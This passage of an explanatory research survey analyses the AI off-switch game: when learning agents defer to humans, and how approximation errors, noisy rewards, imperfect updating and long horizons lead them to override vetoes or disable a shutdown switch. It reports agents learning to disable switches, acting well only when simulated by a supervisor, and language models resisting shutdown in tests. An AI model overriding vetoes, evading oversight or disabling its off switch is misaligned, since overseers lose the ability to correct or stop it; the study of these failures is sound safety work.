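| AssistanceZero, no search at test time | 27.3% | 158 | 80.2% |

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to a noisy reward signal. The shared reward depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the blueprint is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest signal is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the policy learns to build little or nothing before it learns to predict what the human wants. Some other PPO variants did worse than an assistant that does nothing, and one undid a net 14.4% of the goal.

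Inaction leaves the human in control, much as switching off too readily does. But whether a learner errs towards inaction or towards overriding the human depends on what untrained behaviour earns. In the confident robot's hotel game, a policy that picks each of the three options equally often earns about 27 points. Booking beats this by 13.2 points and asking by 13.7, so a learner first learns not to switch off, and this reinforces booking, which overrides the human, almost as much as asking, which defers. The noise that made PPO passive in Minecraft could therefore make it override the human in settings where most actions turn out well.

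One of the fixes for PPO, meant to make learning easier, rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. This made the reward signal less noisy, but it also removed the shared payoff that the off-switch theorem depends on. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting so that it can act instead.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action, as the better networks in the tiger experiment do. Its network has four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the human's next action, and a probability for each block type at each place in the house. Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to simulate what might happen, and training makes the policy output match the moves the search selects.

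Each node in the search tree represents a history of actions, and after each simulated human action the network predicts the goal again from the longer history. The search therefore chooses its moves without knowing the blueprint, but it can account for what it will learn from the human's actions. It does not sample a complete house and plan as if that were the blueprint, and it avoids the mistake of planners that assume they will know the goal after one step.

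The goal prediction treats each place in the house separately, which resembles the mean-field approximation. This does little harm when the search scores a single move, because the score is a sum over blocks and its average depends only on the probabilities at each place. This reasoning would not apply if the goal's value depended on combinations of blocks.

When the researchers removed search at test time, the assistant did just as well, building 27.3% of the goal with the policy output alone. An amortized policy can therefore keep the benefit of having trained with search, at least on average over 1,000 episodes. Memory mattered much more than search at test time, since an assistant without memory contributed nothing in a separate comparison.

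The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with training by imitation, this time using the more realistic human model. A network trained to predict the human's actions without seeing the blueprint built 2.3% of the goal, or 2.9% after further training on an expert assistant's actions, while AssistanceZero built 26%.

Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one example, it had built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

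No experiment in the paper includes an off switch, and the assistant cannot propose an act and wait for an answer. It can only act, or do nothing and watch. Mistakes are also easy to reverse, since a wrong block loses one point and removing it wins the point back. An assistant can therefore do well by acting first and accepting correction afterwards. That habit is valuable, but the off-switch game concerns acts that the human may need to stop beforehand.

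### Rewarding language models for asking

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with another model playing a user whose task the assistant doesn't know. They expect this to give models a reason to ask clarifying questions, but they didn't test it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The conversations being compared usually differ only in the last message, so raters score a clarifying question before the user has replied to it. A search that stops too early has the same problem. Raters can take the user's likely reply into account, but then the policy's deference depends on how well they estimate the value of that reply.

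Another approach is to reward the decision itself, as Dey and colleagues did with their model's choice of strategy. In the hotel game, a trainer who marks each decision as right or wrong gives an equally strong signal whether the margin is half a point or 8 points. This avoids the noise in the outcomes, but the trainer has to know when asking is right. A reward for asking can also be too large. In tests by Li and colleagues, strong models mostly erred by failing to act.

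### How algorithms treat interruptions

Even with unlimited data, different learning algorithms can learn different responses to an off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a human who only wants to keep the robot dry shuts it down and takes it indoors, so it receives no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying a box to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside.

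They call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite many interruptions, it comes to behave as would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether it does so can depend on one term in its updating rule. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate of each action's value and move it towards a target after every step:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (highest estimated value of any next action)
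- Sarsa: reward + γ × (estimated value of the next action actually taken)

When a human replaces the robot's next action, Sarsa updates its value estimates using the replacement, whereas Q-learning uses the action it currently rates highest. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, provided that interruptions leave it enough chances to explore. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a simple change makes it so.

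Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis and ran tests in environments that included two small grid worlds designed by Jan Leike and colleagues in 2017. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. Standard Sarsa learned to disable the switch, and so did an evolution strategy, a method that tries many variants of a policy and keeps those with the highest total reward. Q-learning did not learn to disable it, and neither did a version of Sarsa that uses the next action the agent intended.

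In the other world, the agent passes a bottle of whisky. Drinking it gives a small reward and then makes the agent's movements random. The results were reversed in this world, and the algorithms that had left the switch alone drank the whisky. These algorithms ignore changes to their actions, whether a supervisor or the whisky causes them.

In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it act for real. The evolution strategy learned to do the task properly in simulation but exploit a flaw in the reward when acting for real. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor kept stopping it. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning's behavior despite its lower reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

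All these agents had fixed objectives. Orseau and Armstrong assume the designers specified the reward correctly, and the grid-world agents had no hidden human preference to learn. The tests therefore don't measure whether uncertainty leads an agent to defer. Researchers have reported that some language models resist shutdown in tests.

With a fixed objective, an algorithm that misestimates the effect of interruptions can be safer than one that predicts its reward correctly. In the off-switch game, the same error changes the estimated value of deferring, because Alice's veto depends on something the robot can't see. Suppose the unsure robot asks and then intends to book, and the program records a veto as a forced change from booking to shutting down. Alice approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 points on average. Ignoring the discount, Sarsa learns the correct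 value of asking, 0.6 × 30 = 18. Q-learning values asking at 30, because it uses the value of the better next action, and booking is worth 30 while shutting down is worth 0.

For the confident robot, Q-learning values asking at 45 instead of 40.5. Q-learning's margins are 20 and 5, compared with the true 8 and 0.5. It leaves out the episodes that end in a veto, but it still benefits from Alice's selection, because only the hotels she allowed affect its estimate of what booking is worth after asking.

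This makes Q-learning more deferential than it should be. If Alice answered wrongly 10% of the time, regardless of the stakes, the confident robot would value asking at 44.4 and keep asking, even though the true values would be 36.4 for asking and 40 for booking. The error disappears if the program records her reply as an observation that Rob receives before he acts, because a vetoed robot can then only shut down. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can sometimes make this choice, and that it determines whether Q-learning accounts for an intervention.

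## Robots that know their own reasoning is approximate

So far the robot has treated its estimates as correct, even when they were rough. A more sophisticated robot would allow for mistakes in its own reasoning. Neth argues that these doubts can remove the robot's reason to defer, although one might expect them to make it defer more readily.

### Why free information never hurts an ideal reasoner

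The theorem about free information that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to their own is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Hosiasson had anticipated it in 1931, as had Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note. It compares choosing an act now with first learning which of several results r is true:

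Σ Pr(r) × (value of the best act given r) ≥ value of the best act now

Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. It compares an agent that can pick the best act for each result with one that must use the same act for all of them. Picking separately can't lower the expected total, and it raises it unless one act is best whatever the result. If the unsure hotel robot hears Alice's answer and then decides for itself, it books after a yes and not after a no, which is worth 18 points instead of 10.

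The theorem has three main premises:

- The agent maximises expected value.
- Learning costs nothing, and it doesn't change the available acts or what they are worth. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
- The agent is certain that it will update correctly, by Bayes' rule, and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a "mindworm" to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. Neither has a reason to want information.

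### The argument from imperfect updating

Neth's argument concerns the certainty about updating, and it has four steps:

1. Exact updating is computationally intractable. It is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, a standard way to represent beliefs about many related unknowns, and so is approximating it. With continuous quantities, it isn't even computable in general.
2. Real robots will therefore approximate. A sufficiently advanced one will realise this and give some probability to updating wrongly. Even with unlimited computing power it would be a physical system that can malfunction.
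3. An agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly will, in some decision problem, do best to refuse free information.
4. The robot in the off-switch game defers because the human's reply is informative. If it may not value information, nothing guarantees that it will defer.

The hardness results in the first step concern the worst case. Updating on Alice's veto is easy if the robot's belief is a uniform distribution over U, because the robot only has to cut off the part above zero. Updating becomes hard again when U depends on many unknowns.

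The second step depends on whether the robot trusts its own updating, not on how well it updates. A robot that updates badly still values information if it is certain that it updates well, and even a robot that always updates perfectly may refuse information if it slightly doubts that it will. Designers could try to make the robot certain, but Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent that starts with zero probability of such failures and updates by Bayes' rule will keep that probability at zero, even if it finds evidence of a fault.

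That paper proves the third step and illustrates it with coin flips. Ann knows that a fair coin will be flipped twice. She can bet on the second flip, winning $1 or losing $2, or decline. If she decides before seeing the first flip, she declines. If she sees it, then with probability ε she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second flip will go the other way. She would then take a bet worth −$0.50 on average. Looking at the first flip therefore loses her ε/2 dollars on average, so she should not look.

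In that example the first flip is useless even to a perfect reasoner. Neth's other example uses a coin of unknown bias, where seeing heads should raise the probability of another heads to two thirds. Ann can then make an even bet of $1, worth a third of a dollar on average. But she might overreact and choose a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which is worth −$2 at the correct probability. Looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, so she should refuse if ε is above one seventh. (Neth has her overreact to a confidence of 90%, at which the two bets tie in her eyes, so she has to overreact slightly more than that.)

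The general proof constructs a bet that exploits the mistake. Suppose a report should raise the robot's probability of some event to 60%, but the robot might raise it to 70%. A bet that wins 1 point if the event happens and loses 2 if it doesn't has an expected value of −0.2 at 60% and +0.1 at 70%. If the bet counts only when the report arrives, hearing the report can only make the robot worse off, because it might lead the robot to accept.

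This proves that a harmful decision problem exists for every such agent, but it doesn't show that the off-switch game is one. Neth says that agents with doubts should not always refuse information. In the paper on the off-switch game, Neth responds to the suggestion that failures might be very rare by arguing that a single failure could be irreversible and that there is no good reason to expect failures to be rare. That is a fair objection to calling deference guaranteed. Whether doubt about updating gives the robot a reason to override depends on what happens after the human replies.

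### Who carries out the reply

In the original game, the human's reply takes effect regardless of how Rob interprets it. If Alice says no, Rob is off, and if she says yes, Rob books "as promised", in the words of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The value of deferring therefore depends on Alice's judgement and not on what Rob would conclude from her answer. Rob could expect to misunderstand her completely and still value deferring at 18.

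Rob's doubt about his own judgement is then a reason not to act alone. Suppose the confident robot sees a 10% chance that a mistake in its reasoning has shifted its whole belief 50 points too high, in which case U ranges from −60 to 40. Booking is now worth 35 instead of 40, and deferring to a rational Alice is worth 37.25 instead of 40.5. The deference margin rises from 0.5 to 2.25.

If Rob has to read Alice's reply and carry it out, its reading errors have the same effect as her errors. If δ is the chance that Rob mistakes a yes for a no or a no for a yes, deferring is worth 18 − 26δ to the unsure robot and 40.5 − 41δ to the confident one, so they again stop deferring when the error rate exceeds about 31% and 1.2%, respectively. The two kinds of error also add up. If Alice answers wrongly 1% of the time and Rob independently misreads her 0.5% of the time, the reply goes wrong about 1.5%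 of the time. The confident robot would still defer with either error alone, but the combined rate is above its 1.2% limit, so it books without asking.

The two directions of error have very different effects. If Rob wrongly drops an approved booking with probability x, and wrongly goes ahead after a veto with probability y, asking is worth

- 18(1 − x) − 8y for the unsure robot, compared with 10 for booking at once
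- 40.5(1 − x) − 0.5y for the confident robot, compared with 40

If x is zero, asking is never worse than booking, however large y is. Even a robot that expects to ignore every veto is indifferent between the two, because it will book either way. If y is zero, the unsure robot stops asking when x exceeds 44%, and the confident one stops when x exceeds 1.2%. So the robot avoids asking almost entirely because it risks losing good bookings, while the danger to Alice is that it ignores her vetoes.

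Suppose Rob hears the words correctly but updates its belief inaccurately. After a veto, the confident robot should expect the hotel to be worth −5, so an error of just over 5 points would make it book anyway. After an approval, it should expect 45, so only an error of more than 45 points would make it drop the booking. Moderate errors therefore lead it to ignore vetoes, not approvals. A robot that knew this about itself would still be willing to ask, but would sometimes book the hotel after Alice had said no.

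When x is above zero, Neth's conclusion holds for hotel bookings as well as for specially constructed bets. However small x is, a sufficiently confident robot will book without asking. If Rob's belief is uniform, 100 points wide and extends down to −L, with L below 50, Rob refuses to ask when x is greater than L²/(100 − L)², even if it never ignores a veto. For example, when x is 0.1%, a belief that ranges from −3 to 97 is enough.

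Neth notes in a footnote that the argument depends on how Alice's reply takes effect. If it takes effect automatically, Rob might refuse to defer because Alice's signal may mislead. If Rob decides what to do after hearing her, misleading signals are no reason to refuse, but Rob might still refuse because the information has negative value. "Deferring" might then mean learning what Alice wants and ignoring it. Neth adds that the difference doesn't matter in the original game, where Rob is certain both to update correctly and to learn what Alice really prefers.

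The argument from imperfect updating therefore applies to a robot that treats a shutdown command as a message to interpret, not to a switch that works by itself. A physical power switch is closer to the original game than an instruction typed to a language model, which the model has to understand and then act on.

### When to stop thinking

Thinking can also change a robot's mind without any new observation. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem extends to this case if the agent regards the coming change as genuine learning, which requires its present probabilities to equal the average of those it expects to have afterwards. Under that condition, thinking that takes no time or energy never lowers expected value. Real thinking takes both, so a robot has to decide when to stop.

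Stuart Russell worked on this problem with Eric Wefald decades before the off-switch game. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the *value of computation*: the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops computing and takes the action that currently looks best.

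Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove a limit on how long such an agent thinks. If each computation costs c, the expected number of computations is at most

(value of perfect information) / c

Suppose Rob doesn't know how reliable Alice is, and thinks it equally likely that asking is better than booking by half a point or worse by half a point. Settling the question is worth 0.25 points on average. If the margin is 8 points either way, settling it is worth 4. With a cost of 0.01 points per simulation, and the noise levels of the two hotel robots when they use separate samples for each option, the numbers are:

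| | Margin of 8 points | Margin of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| Value of settling the question | 4 | 0.25 |
| Largest expected number of simulations | 400 | 25 |
| Simulations needed to be right 99% of the time | about 210 | about 70,000 |

The number of simulations worth running is proportional to the margin, but the number needed grows with the margin's inverse square. So a robot that thinks only as long as it seems worthwhile will often settle large margins correctly and leave small ones to its default, the option that looked best before it finished. In many designs the default would be to override Alice, because the robot can value booking by averaging U, but to value asking it must also predict her reply. If the default were to ask, stopping early would leave Alice in control.

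The robot estimates that it loses little if it stops thinking early, and if its belief is sound, it is right to stop. But an overconfident robot uses its faulty belief to decide whether to think further, so it doesn't examine cases where overriding the human could do real harm.

Robots also have to estimate the value of computation, and they stop too soon if they use the common shortcut of assuming that the next computation will be the last. Suppose Rob thinks there is a 25% chance that asking is 4 points better than booking, and a 75% chance that it is 4 points worse. Rob can run a calculation to check which is true, but the result is right only two times out of three. One result in favour of asking raises the 25% to 40%, which isn't enough to change Rob's choice, so under the shortcut the calculation has no value and Rob books without running it. Two favourable results would raise it to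 57%, and Rob would ask. Running two calculations adds about 0.11 points on average, much more than the 0.02 lost if each carries a penalty of 0.01.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever this shortcut calls for more thinking, so does the optimal policy, so its only mistake about when to stop is stopping too early. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), call the assumption "untenable in general". Even so, their Othello program used it to beat a standard search that examined significantly more positions. A shortcut that works well in games can still miss a small advantage of deferring.

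The robot also can't avoid the problem by calculating exactly how long to think. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is itself intractable, though some reasoning about what to compute can be better than none.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian propose judging an agent's program instead of its individual decisions. They point out that no agent outside trivial environments can always take the best action given its information, as a perfectly rational agent would, because choosing takes time. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment.

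In the original off-switch game, a bounded-optimal program can be very simple. Deferring to a rational human is optimal whatever the robot believes, so no program can do better than one that always defers. Such a program doesn't need to plan or estimate Δ, so planning error can't change its decision.

This changes if asking lowers the payoff. In the earlier mixture of common and rare hotel decisions, where waiting for Alice loses 1 point, always booking beats always asking, and telling the two kinds of decision apart adds only 0.35 points. If telling them apart takes more than 0.35 points' worth of computation, the best of these programs never asks. Bounded optimality allows for limited computing power, but it still uses the game's payoff, which gives no separate value to human control.

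### When to let another agent choose

The off-switch game is one case of a more general question: when should an agent prefer someone else's choice to its own? Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, say that you defer to an expert if, for every decision, you would rather have the expert's opinions settle it than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call *Total Trust*. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

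your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is also at least t

The condition doesn't require you to adopt the expert's exact estimate, or the expert to be sure of being right. It also implies that if you learn that the expert rates one option at least as highly as another, you should do the same.

For a single act and an off switch, this comparison requires Rob to expect the act to be worth at least zero after Alice approves it and at most zero after she vetoes it. Δ is zero or more exactly when both conditions hold, because the first makes deferring at least as good as switching off and the second makes it at least as good as overriding. Alice's answer only has to be good enough evidence about the sign of U to settle the choice, so she doesn't have to know U precisely or know more than Rob about everything.

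Total Trust requires much more, because it covers every quantity and every threshold. If it fails, there is some decision that the robot would rather make itself. So a robot can have good reason to defer about hotels but not about everything its off switch might stop. Dorst and colleagues discuss limited trust of this kind, such as trusting a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

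An agent with limited trust in someone may also want to make the final decision itself. An essay on *local trust* describes a forecaster who is sometimes 75% confident of rain when, given what you know, the right figure is 70%. You would rather let her choose your bets than choose without her forecast, but you would do even better to hear it and then bet on 70%. Likewise, a robot that would let a human decide rather than act without the human's input might still prefer to hear the human's opinion and keep control.

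If Alice can answer only yes or no and Rob has no other information to add, keeping the last word gains Rob nothing when Δ is positive, because either answer would convince it to follow her decision about whether to book. If Rob might misread her answer, a reply that takes effect automatically is strictly better. For the unsure robot, such a reply is worth 18, while keeping the last word is worth 18 − 26δ. If Alice gave a detailed opinion, or Rob knew something she didn't, Rob would have to weigh the benefit of combining their knowledge against the risk of misreading her.

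The same condition applies to a robot's trust in its own later opinions. Dorst and colleagues give an example where you are undecided between two possibilities, and an adviser would be 90% confident in the first if it were true and 80% confident in the second if it were true. You should let her make any bet between them for you, even though she is less certain than someone who knew what her opinion revealed. If these were your own future opinions, reached without new evidence, they would depart from exact updating but still improve every decision.

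This doesn't contradict Neth's proof, which assumes that departures from exact updating are unrelated to which act is really best. That assumption is reasonable for errors from random sampling or from treating related unknowns as independent, because those errors depend only on the evidence and the method. It is less reasonable for a robot that hasn't finished working out what its evidence implies. When such a robot hears the human's reply and thinks again, it may depart from its earlier probabilities because it has corrected a mistake in them, and it then has a reason to welcome the reply.

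## Many decisions and a switch that stays disabled

The off-switch game ends after one round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left sequences of decisions to future work, and so did *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. A robot in use makes many decisions, and a switch it disables in one round may stay disabled in all later rounds.

### Small errors over many decisions

Suppose a robot wrongly overrides the human in 0.1% of its decisions, and the errors are independent. Its chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without an override is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so it has a 63% chance of overriding at least once. Reducing that chance to below 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. At temperature 1, the unsure hotel robot overrides only 0.03% of the time, but over 1,000 such decisions it has more than a one in four chance of overriding Alice at least once.

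Independence is a fair assumption for errors that come from fresh randomness, such as sampling noise or exploration, but a deterministic policy makes the same error every time a situation recurs. Suppose such a policy is wrong in 0.1% of situations, and its 1,000 decisions consist of 100 situations that each occur ten times. It has about a 90% chance of never overriding. Otherwise, it overrides every time it meets a situation it gets wrong.

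Deterministic errors are also easier to find. Testing each of the 100 situations once reveals all of them. The robot that errs at random passes 100 tests about 90% of the time, yet has a 63% chance of overriding at least once in the next 1,000 decisions. This advantage disappears if situations rarely repeat. When every decision is new, the deterministic policy's errors accumulate as fast as the random ones.

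Most learning theory is about average performance, which can look excellent even when the total risk is very high. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead multiplies the chances of avoiding irreparable harm at each step. For example, suppose the chance of an irreparable mistake at step t is 1/(t + 1). Over 1,000 steps the average chance is only 0.65%, and it tends to zero with more steps, but the chance of avoiding every mistake is 1 in 1,001. If the chance at each step is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the robot's chance of avoiding every mistake stays above one half, however long it runs.

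Plaut and colleagues model an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in the worst case, the agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The agent can safely ask less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, and if what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same idea by having the agent act by itself in situations close to ones it has asked about, and ask in all others. The mentor in this model is always available, so the agent can't lose the ability to ask.

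### A mistake that lasts

An unneeded question causes a delay, but disabling the switch removes every later chance to correct the robot, including the chance to fix the planning error that led it to disable the switch. If Alice can still switch Rob off, she can stop him after the first strange booking and have someone repair the planner.

The difference is large even when the two mistakes are equally rare. Suppose the unsure robot makes 1,000 bookings and has a 0.1% chance of error each time:

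| Effect of an error | Expected number of bookings affected | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rob asks when he needn't, which wastes 1 point | 1 | 1 |
| Rob skips one question | 1 | 8 |
| Rob disables the switch for good | 368 | about 2,950 |

An exact planner would take this into account. It would calculate that skipping one question loses only the margin on that booking, while disabling the switch also loses the margin on every later booking. Even the confident robot, with a margin of half a point, would lose 500 points by disabling the switch before 1,000 such bookings. A planner that looks one step ahead calculates a loss of half a point in both cases, so it would disable the switch as readily as it would skip a question.

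### How learning shrinks the margin

Suppose a robot starts with no information about an act's value and receives observations with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 2. After n observations, its belief has a standard deviation of 2/√n. If the mean stays at 1 and the human is rational, the normal formula for the margin gives:

| Observations | Standard deviation σ | Chance that the act is harmful | Margin Δ | Planning error that can flip the decision |
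|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 0.0021 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 1.3% | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 36 | 0.33 | 0.13% | 0.00013 | 0.00006 |

A planner accurate to within 0.001 therefore loses its guarantee at about the 20th observation. A planner ten times as accurate keeps it only until about the 34th, and one a hundred times as accurate only until about the 48th.

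The table shows only the case in which the evidence keeps confirming that the act is good. After four observations, the robot can't know that this will happen. It should expect the margin after 36 observations to average about 0.013, a hundred times the figure in the table, because in some cases the evidence will bring the mean close to zero. A planner that assumes its best estimate will never change ignores those cases, so it undervalues keeping the switch.

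If the human sometimes errs, even a robot that plans exactly stops deferring after finitely many observations. Under Agrawal and colleagues' threshold, the robot in the table should defer only while the number of observations, n, is at most 2/β, which is 20 when β = 0.1. The human's errors also shrink the margin before it reaches zero, so a planner accurate to 0.001 would lose its guarantee earlier, at about the 16th observation.

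In Milli and colleagues' repeated game, a less rational human gives noisier evidence, so the robot learns more slowly but eventually gains more from disobeying. Slow learning therefore delays disobedience but does not prevent it.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's reply is the only new source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the robot has another source, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* treats the absence of another source as a third condition for deference, besides calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

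Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made a broader version of this objection, called the *problem of fully updated deference*. According to *updated deference*, an article on the forum LessWrong, a machine unsure of its objective has a better option than letting people shut it down. It can learn what it needs by observing them, then pursue the objective itself. Once it has learned all it can, it averages over any remaining uncertainty and acts as if its objective were fixed. A machine that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it can act on what it will learn.

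The hotel game shows when the argument works. Suppose Rob can disable the switch, learn exactly what Alice wants by reading her old hotel reviews, and then decide. For the unsure robot, this is worth 18 points, the same as asking a rational Alice. If Alice's replies are wrong 10% of the time, asking is worth only 15.4 points, so a robot that plans exactly disables the switch. A QMDP planner would make the same choice, and in this case it correctly assumes that it will soon know U.

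According to the LessWrong article, if designers made the machine believe that it can't learn the objective from people, it would lose its reason to defer, since it defers only because people's behaviour is evidence about the objective.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell. Russell replied that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an act the robot can propose, so the theorem applies to it unless the robot is already certain what the human will decide. He also objected that the machine in Yudkowsky's example is certain of a very bad objective, which could happen only if its prior assigned the right one zero probability. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. In his view, every learning rule anyone knows how to state would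 by then have led it far from human values.

Under the game's assumptions, Russell is right that a robot facing a rational human never does better by forcing through its plan to keep observing than by proposing it. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if the robot expects the human to err or has a prior that excludes the truth, and both may well be true of real systems.

The argument is about machines that reason exactly, and approximation weakens deference in a different way. An exact robot that faces a rational human and has no other source of information still asks after 20 observations, or after 2,000. A planner accurate to 0.001 may override the human at the 20th observation, when it still gives the act a 1.3% chance of being harmful and could learn more by asking without losing anything. The guarantee of deference therefore fails while the robot is still uncertain, even if its prior is sound.

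Approximation can also favour deference here. A planner with a short horizon may never find the plan to disable the switch, study Alice's reviews and then book, because the benefit comes too many steps later.

### Planning over a long horizon

A planner that looks many steps ahead adds up its estimates for each step, and their errors add up too. If each step's estimate is wrong by up to e and the discount factor is γ, the total can be wrong by

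e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 100 times the error at each step.

How much the accumulated error matters depends on whether the margin accumulates too. Suppose the confident robot considers skipping a single question, and asking it has a margin of 0.5 points. If the robot compares only that round, it is sure to ask as long as its estimates are accurate to within 0.25 points. If it compares totals over a long future, each step's estimate must be accurate to within 0.0025 points, because the errors add up while the margin stays at 0.5. Now suppose the robot considers disabling the switch for good. If every later booking also has a margin of 0.5 points, the switch is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 points, and an error of up to 0.25 points per step is tolerable again. But if learning soon reduces the later margins to almost nothing, the switch is worth little more than 0.5 points,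 while the total error can still be 100 times the error per step.

These worst cases require errors in the same direction at every step. Independent random errors partly cancel and grow only about sevenfold at γ = 0.99. Errors also cancel when two options lead to nearly the same future, as asking a question and skipping it often do. Disabling the switch leads to a different future, which the planner has to estimate separately, so the errors may not cancel.

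The robot's future usefulness can also weaken the case for deferring. In the hotel game, a veto stops one booking. If a veto instead shuts Rob down permanently, as in Nayebi's multi-step version of the game, Alice also loses the help he would have given her later. Suppose that help is worth V points, regardless of the hotel's value. A rational Alice then switches Rob off only if the hotel is worth less than −V. The unsure robot's margin falls from 8 points to 4.5 if V is 10, to 2 if V is 20, and to zero if V is 40 or more, because no hotel is bad enough to justify losing him. A switch that lets people pause, repair and restart the robot preserves more of the margin.

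Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, explains that the general problem has no simple formula because asking affects the future state of the world, what each side believes, and later opportunities for correction, and the calculation must handle all three together. Tong simplifies the problem by letting beliefs, but not physical consequences, carry over between rounds, and leaves the full problem open.

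In Tong's example, a warehouse robot detects that a shelf is about to give way, but its supervisor can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, which gives the planned grasp an expected value of +49, so she would allow it even if the robot asked. Asking carries a 100-point penalty, so the robot goes ahead without asking, with an expected loss of 840. Over repeated rounds, she can learn that the robot asks when it has seen a hazard, and she will then stop it when it asks. A planner that looks only one round ahead doesn't count this benefit.

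### A multi-step game with a guarantee

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) prove a result about deferring over many steps. At each step, a fixed, pretrained policy proposes an action. The AI chooses to *play*, which carries out the action, or to *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees.

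The main theorem has two conditions:

- The game is a *Markov potential game*. This means that there is a single function of both players' policies, the potential, and whenever one player changes policy, that player's expected value changes by exactly as much as the potential.
- The part of the human's value that the potential leaves out does not fall when the AI plays instead of asking. Overman and Bayati call this the *ask-burden assumption*. It rules out humans who benefit from being asked for its own sake.

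Under these conditions, if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in some state, the human doesn't lose. This is because the AI's gain equals the rise in the potential, and the human's value changes by that rise plus a term assumed to be nonnegative. A further theorem extends the result to a series of such changes, as long as the AI gains from each one.

Both conditions hold if the AI and the human have the same reward. The theorem then amounts to little more than the claim that what benefits one benefits the other. It also doesn't guarantee that the AI will ask, only that a correct decision to stop asking is harmless.

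The theorem uses the AI's true gain, but an approximate planner acts on an estimate. With a planning error of ε, it may play even when playing is worse by up to 2ε, and the same proof then shows only that the human loses at most 2ε. After 100 such changes, the limit is 200ε. Overman and Bayati derive a similar limit for rewards that aren't quite shared. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, a change that benefits the AI can leave the human worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 4 points.

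They also study a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions and charges a small cost for asking and overseeing. If some pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, then among the safe pairs there is one that needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the cost further without giving up safety. To make every optimal policy safe, the penalty must exceed

(cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ)η)

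where η is the smallest chance of a violation under any unsafe policy. The required penalty therefore grows with the horizon. The condition that η is above zero is also strong, because a policy that randomises can usually make violations as rare as it likes without eliminating them.

Unlike disabling a switch permanently, playing in this game avoids oversight for only one step, and the AI can ask again at the next. The AI also doesn't have to learn what the human wants. Tong points out that both players have full information, and Overman and Bayati say the AI's reason to ask comes from the reward it learns from, not from uncertainty about preferences. The theorem is therefore about when to ask, and leaves open whether a robot would keep a switch it could remove for good.

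In the main experiment, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned the roles of AI and human on tasks such as giving party guests access to a smart lock. Across ten training runs, the AI asked in 97.9% to 100% of risky states, and in only 3.9% of safe ones on average. If it asked 97.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have an 88% chance of skipping at least one question in 100 risky decisions. But the tested policy always takes its preferred action, so it would probably miss the same states each time. After a skipped question in this game, the human could still oversee the next decision if the AI asked.

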